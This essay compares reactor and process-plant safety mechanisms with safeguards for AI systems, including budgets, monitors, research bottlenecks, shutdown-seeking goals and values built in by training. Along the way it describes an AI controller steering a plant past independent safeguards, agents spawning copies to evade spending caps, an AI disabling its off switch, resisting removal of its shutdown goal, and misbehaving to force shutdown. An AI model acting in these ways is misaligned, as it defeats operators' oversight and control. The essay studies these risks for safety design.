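A chemical batch can keep producing heat after a shutdown, as a nuclear reactor does through decay heat, but the batch's heat output can also grow. If the unreacted ingredients can still release 200 kilojoules per kilogram and the mixture absorbs 2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, a loss of cooling could warm it by 100°C. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, so after the first 30 degrees the mixture would release heat about eight times as fast. Adding one ingredient slowly is a better design, provided it reacts as it arrives, because stopping the feed then stops most of the heat.

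Hospitals and grids have to keep running, so they cannot rely on a trip that stops everything. They need a simpler form of control to take over. For example, a speed governor on each power plant raises output when the grid's frequency drops. With a typical setting of 4%, a 1% fall in frequency calls for an extra 25% of the plant's rated output, without any message from a control center. The grid runs less efficiently this way than under a good central controller, but it can leave time to fix the problem.

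Switching off a data center is safe in itself, but it can cause harm elsewhere if a hospital or water company depends on the center's computing.

Manual fallback works only if staff can still run the plant by hand. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Verma and Williams write that the nuclear industry has long regarded its workers as an essential safety system. At Fukushima Unit 1, nobody on shift had ever operated the cooling system they needed in the accident. Staff at a plant that normally runs itself would get even less practice, so they would need to run it by hand regularly.

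### Do the lessons of nuclear safety transfer to AI?

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend defense in depth for advanced AI, which means using several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on one. They argue that advanced AI has the three features that lead other fields to adopt this approach: failures do great damage, the systems are complex, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

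The main example is an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The breakup and fall defeated three of them, and only the last, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. The accident supports having many layers, but it also shows the danger of common causes, since one event defeated three layers.

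Critics reply that AI differs too much from nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from one for the other. The objections include AI's many uses, the difficulty of detecting software, the large role of private developers and disagreement about what the risks are. Much of this debate concerns weapons and treaties, but three differences matter more for plant safety.

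Unlike software, a reactor cannot copy itself or run in many places at once, and a worn breaker in one plant does not wear out the breaker in another. But if 50 small reactors use the same AI controller, one fault in it can affect them all. If each reactor independently needed attention 1% of the time, one operator overseeing all 50 would face three or more at once about 1.4% of the time, which a small backup team could handle. A bad software update could make all 50 need attention at once. Rules that let one person oversee a fleet should therefore take shared software into account.

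An AI controller's failures may also be non-random. If three independent safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous conditions, a random disturbance gets past all three about once in a million times, but a controller that finds a condition they all miss can defeat them every time by steering the plant into it. Reliability figures from nuclear plants cannot measure this risk because they are based on accidental failures.

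The hazards of AI are also harder to define. A pressurized water reactor can trip at 2,385 pounds per square inch because engineers know what pressure does to steel. Nobody has a comparable scale for deception or dangerous advice, so a designer does not know what to measure or where to set the limit. Verma and Williams see a related problem in safety cases, the structured arguments that a design is safe. The few attempts to write them for AI cover hypothetical systems and fall well short of the certainty that nuclear regulators expect.

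Hatz replies to critics that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This fits the evidence from plants. Nuclear reliability estimates transfer poorly because they are based on the assumption that nothing is searching for gaps in the safeguards. Physical limits transfer much better when AI runs a plant, because the hazard is still heat, pressure or speed. The overspeed bolt moves at the same turbine speed whether the cause is a broken wire or a deliberate command. When an AI system does harm through information alone, such as by planning a cyberattack, there may be no equivalent quantity for a physical device to limit.

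## Whether AI systems have self-limiting feedback

Reactor fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats, which lowers its power without a separate device like a turbine's overspeed bolt. An AI system would have similar feedback if becoming more dangerous made it slower, weaker or more likely to stop.

An AI system's equivalent of a negative reactivity coefficient would have to grow with the dangerous quantity, oppose it, act before serious harm occurs, and be impossible for the system to remove. Feedback in reactors does not always meet all four conditions. Boiling in Chernobyl's core increased with power but raised it further. Expansion in EBR-II's core lowered the power, but it acted in time only if the pumps slowed gradually. At the FFTF, a controller could have undone the effect of the gas expansion modules by restarting the pumps.

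For AI, the dangerous quantity is hard to define. Most proposals use capability, or its growth rate, as a proxy for harm. The table applies the four conditions to five candidates.

| Candidate | Grows with the danger? | Opposes it? | Fast enough? | Out of the system's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and power limits on chips | Only with heat | Slows all computing equally | Yes, for heat | Mostly, but better software needs less computing |
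| Budgets and permissions | Only if each use costs more than the last | Caps the total | Yes | If another system keeps the accounts |
| Bottlenecks in AI research | Possibly | Slows growth without stopping it | Unknown | No |
| A goal of being shut down | Starts at a threshold | Yes, if training instills the right goal | Only if the AI does not delay | Uncertain |
| Values built in by training | Not known | Yes, if they hold | Yes | Uncertain |

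### Heat and power limits

A processor has negative feedback on its own temperature. As it nears its temperature limit, control circuits lower its clock speed and voltage within a fraction of a second, which reduces the heat it produces. If the chip still gets too hot, it switches itself off.

The chip loses little speed in the process. Its power consumption is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If voltage and speed fall together, power varies with about the cube of the speed. Halving the heat therefore costs

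1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.21

or about a fifth of the speed, so a ten-hour calculation takes 12.6 hours.

The feedback also responds to the wrong quantity, heat, since a chip gives off about as much of it when a model writes a recipe as when it writes malware. A limit on a building's electricity caps how much its chips can compute each second, and slower computing gives people more time to notice a problem. But an algorithm that needs half as many calculations can do twice as much within the same limit.

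### Budgets and permissions

An operator can give an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, a fixed allowance of money, computing time or actions, and the agent stops when the allowance runs out. This limits the total the agent can use, as a small supply tank limits how much chemical a faulty pump can add to drinking water. But it does not slow the agent down before that point, and a more capable model can do more with the same allowance.

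A designer could add a response that grows with use by deducting one unit from an agent's allowance for the first action, two for the second, and so on. An allowance of 5,000 units then covers 99 actions, and 10,000 units cover 140, so doubling the allowance allows only 41% more actions. An agent could get around this by starting a second agent with its own 5,000 units, which would give the pair 198 actions. An agent and any others it started would therefore have to share one allowance, kept in a system that none of them could alter. Even a shared allowance would limit only the number of actions, and a single action can do great harm.

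Permissions that expire, like the proposed chip licenses, limit how long a system can run, but they do not expire sooner if the system becomes more dangerous. That would require judging what the system is doing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a monitor that checks its agents' actions before they take effect. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. The monitor is like a reactor trip because it depends on detecting the problem.

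A second monitor examines completed work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers. If the number of flagged transcripts doubled and reviewers still read 50, the share they read would halve. Human review would then weaken as activity grew, unlike a negative feedback, which would strengthen.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI systems now help to develop their successors, which could make progress speed up. It could also slow down, if each advance makes the next one harder to find. In a simple model of this feedback, A is the level of AI software, E is research effort, and the proportional growth rate of A is

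(1/A) dA/dt = k E^λ A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves.

If AI systems do the research and the number of chips stays fixed, E may rise in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

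| λ − β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years. That can't happen, so something outside the model would have to limit the growth. In the bottom row, the feedback is negative, but it only slows the growth, whereas a reactor with negative feedback can settle at a steady power. The software still becomes a thousand times better.

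Research also needs chips for experiments. If effort depends equally on labor and computing, E is proportional to the square root of each. With computing fixed, doubling labor then raises E by only 41%, and growth speeds up only if λ is more than twice β. Work that AI cannot do also limits how much research can speed up. If a tenth of the work has to follow the rest and stays at human speed, research as a whole can run at most ten times as fast.

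#### Current estimates

AI capability is growing quickly, at least in software. The evaluation organization METR tracks it with time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on METR's original plot these horizons doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

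This doubling time holds up well under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

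The trend isn't enough to determine whether λ exceeds β, because companies have also been adding chips and staff. Growing investment could have offset a negative feedback and kept the doubling time steady.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家 reports that the share was below 1% in February, and that by August Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models rate how automated each task was, so the estimate depends on Claude's judgment of its own role.

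METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI assistance speeds up progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the analysts treated the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main steps of the analysis.

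Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He writes that, by a simple extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He examines how strongly each step in the loop leads to the next, rather than estimating λ or β. Better models now supply much more research labor than he had expected. That labor roughly doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in computing. This rules out the strictest view, that progress can go no faster than its slowest-growing input. But a shortage of computing could still limit progress later, and some improvements may appear only in larger training runs. Davidson concludes that the evidence for self-accelerating progress "still could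 go either way". Even if progress does not accelerate itself, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

Judgment may be another bottleneck. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on choosing a research direction.

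None of these bottlenecks would be a dependable safeguard, because AI companies are trying to remove them by buying more chips and using AI to make experiments cheaper. In a reactor, by contrast, no amount of research stops hot uranium from absorbing neutrons. A research bottleneck also doesn't reduce the capability a model already has.

### A goal of being shut down

Most goals give a capable AI system a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. If operators wait until a system is dangerously capable before shutting it down, the system may already be able to stop them.

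In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. Useful work would be its secondary goal, or something it had to complete before its operators turned it off. A system too weak to reach the off switch would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would turn itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

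The design uses two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple off switch just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Any dangerous ability should let the AI escape the inner sandbox before it can use that ability for anything else. For example, if the danger is unrestricted access to the web, a single visit to a particular website could trigger the shutdown. If the danger is manipulation, the trigger could be solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as they are easier than manipulating the operators.

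#### Earlier versions of the idea

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximize its total future reward. The agent's reward after shutdown is zero. Suppose it expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.4 each. Continuing is worth 4, so it avoids shutdown. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −6 and shutdown is still worth zero, so the agent seeks shutdown. In ordinary reinforcement learning models, changing every reward by the same amount does not affect behavior.

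The paper suggests using this as a tripwire. Designers would not need to write down a condition that a clever agent could evade, because the agent would shut itself down as soon as it was competent enough. But the proof concerns an ideal agent that no computer can run. Martin and colleagues also found that each time such an agent survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because it can never observe its own death. An agent that had failed to shut itself down several times might similarly conclude that it couldn't, and stop trying.

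*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's only final goal. In one example, the off button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI earns access by completing tasks, but if it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off.

They argue that this goal is easier to define than human well-being. Designers could describe it as reducing the system's computing below a threshold, and reward the system in training whenever it pressed an off button. The goal also leaves less room for excess. A machine told to make a thousand paperclips might keep counting them, or make more in case it had miscounted, but a machine that has switched itself off can do nothing further.

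#### How it could go wrong

An AI might shut itself down in a harmful way. In Conitzer's extreme example, it blows up the world. An AI might also create other AI systems to make sure that it stayed off. Goldstein and Robinson discuss an AI that regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy every one of them. Specifying a quick and gentle shutdown would help, but, as usual, it is difficult to define "gentle" precisely.

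The AI could also misbehave until its operators switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehavior an ineffective way to get shut down, for instance by cutting the system's computing power almost to zero instead of turning it off. They add that if an attempt fails, the designers can try again. That is reasonable when the misbehavior is producing disturbing pictures, as in their example, but not when the first attempt does irreversible damage.

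Another danger is that an AI might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make the shutdown more certain. Conitzer notes that today's language models respond to their training as well as to their instructions, so a model trained to complete every task might finish the secondary one before shutting down. Training could also produce a goal that matches the intended one in every test but differs from it elsewhere. For example, an AI that valued pressing the shutdown button, instead of being off, would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

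The operators may be the weakest part of the scheme. If an AI shut itself down before doing its job, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI. Doing this repeatedly, perhaps in competition with other companies, would be like raising a reactor's trip limit after every trip. Conitzer also describes a company or society that has depended on an AI for years when the AI finds a way to switch itself off. Going back to an older model might not help if the cause was a newly published discovery, because the older model could use that discovery too. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

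#### What a proof would need

Conitzer sets out assumptions under which no one would ever create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of capabilities, a weaker set must be enough to open the inner sandbox. Before building a stronger system, developers must test one that can open the inner sandbox but is not yet dangerous. That system must immediately press the button, and the developers must then stop.

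The testing assumption is demanding. If a company tests a new model every four months and time horizons double in that period, each model handles tasks roughly twice as long as the last. To be sure of catching a model between the level that opens the inner sandbox and the dangerous level, the first would have to be less than half the second. A sudden jump in ability would require a wider gap. Dangerous abilities also don't all grow at the same rate as time horizons.

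The safety valve therefore meets the four conditions only if several other requirements are met. It does nothing below its threshold, so it resembles a trip more than a reactivity coefficient. It also fails the test of independence from the controller, which has to press the button. Goldstein and Robinson point out that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. This resistance would help against a thief who wanted to disable the safeguard, but it would hinder designers who had found a mistake in it.

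Copying could also weaken the safeguard, because copies with the goal would switch themselves off when they could, leaving any that had lost it running. Whether AI systems accept shutdown without a special goal is unsettled. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, considered it unclear whether current training methods would lead to resistance.

### Safety built in by training

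Some researchers think safety has to come from how a model learns, because people can bypass or remove anything added later. Developers usually train a language model to predict huge amounts of text and only afterward train it to behave well. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares the second step to putting lipstick on a pig. It notes that users easily get around such training, and cites evidence that further training for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo it.

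One proposal is to rewrite the training text so that values are present from the start. An existing model would turn the text into the experiences of a single narrator, who might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather instead of an encyclopedia. The material would progress from simple to difficult, with definitions of honesty coming long before ethical dilemmas. This is meant to make the model's skills and values hard to separate.

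The paper compares this to nuclear history. It says early reactors had inherent weaknesses that engineers tried to contain with safety devices, until Chernobyl showed that the devices were not enough. The comparison fits Chernobyl fairly well, since the core gained power as its coolant boiled and the control rods at first added reactivity when inserted. But later reactors kept their control rods, because feedback alone can leave a core hot and able to restart.

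Values built in this way would come closest to the fuel's own feedback, because they would be part of what makes the system work. Aydin and colleagues offer ideas but no experiment, so they have not yet shown that this is possible, and nothing in the method makes the values stronger as capability grows. Someone with a copy of the model's weights could also try to train the values away. The harder the values are to remove, the more the method depends on choosing the right ones at the start. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that early training may not be enough and could instead be one of several layers of protection.

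As with a reactor's trip channels, that layer adds less protection the more causes of failure it shares with the others. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that defeat one would also defeat others. Built-in values and a shutdown goal both depend on training, which may instill something the designers didn't intend. A sudden jump in capability could defeat both, and a company might skip either one if including it made the product less useful. A budget kept on a separate computer can also fail, but not because the model learned the wrong goal.
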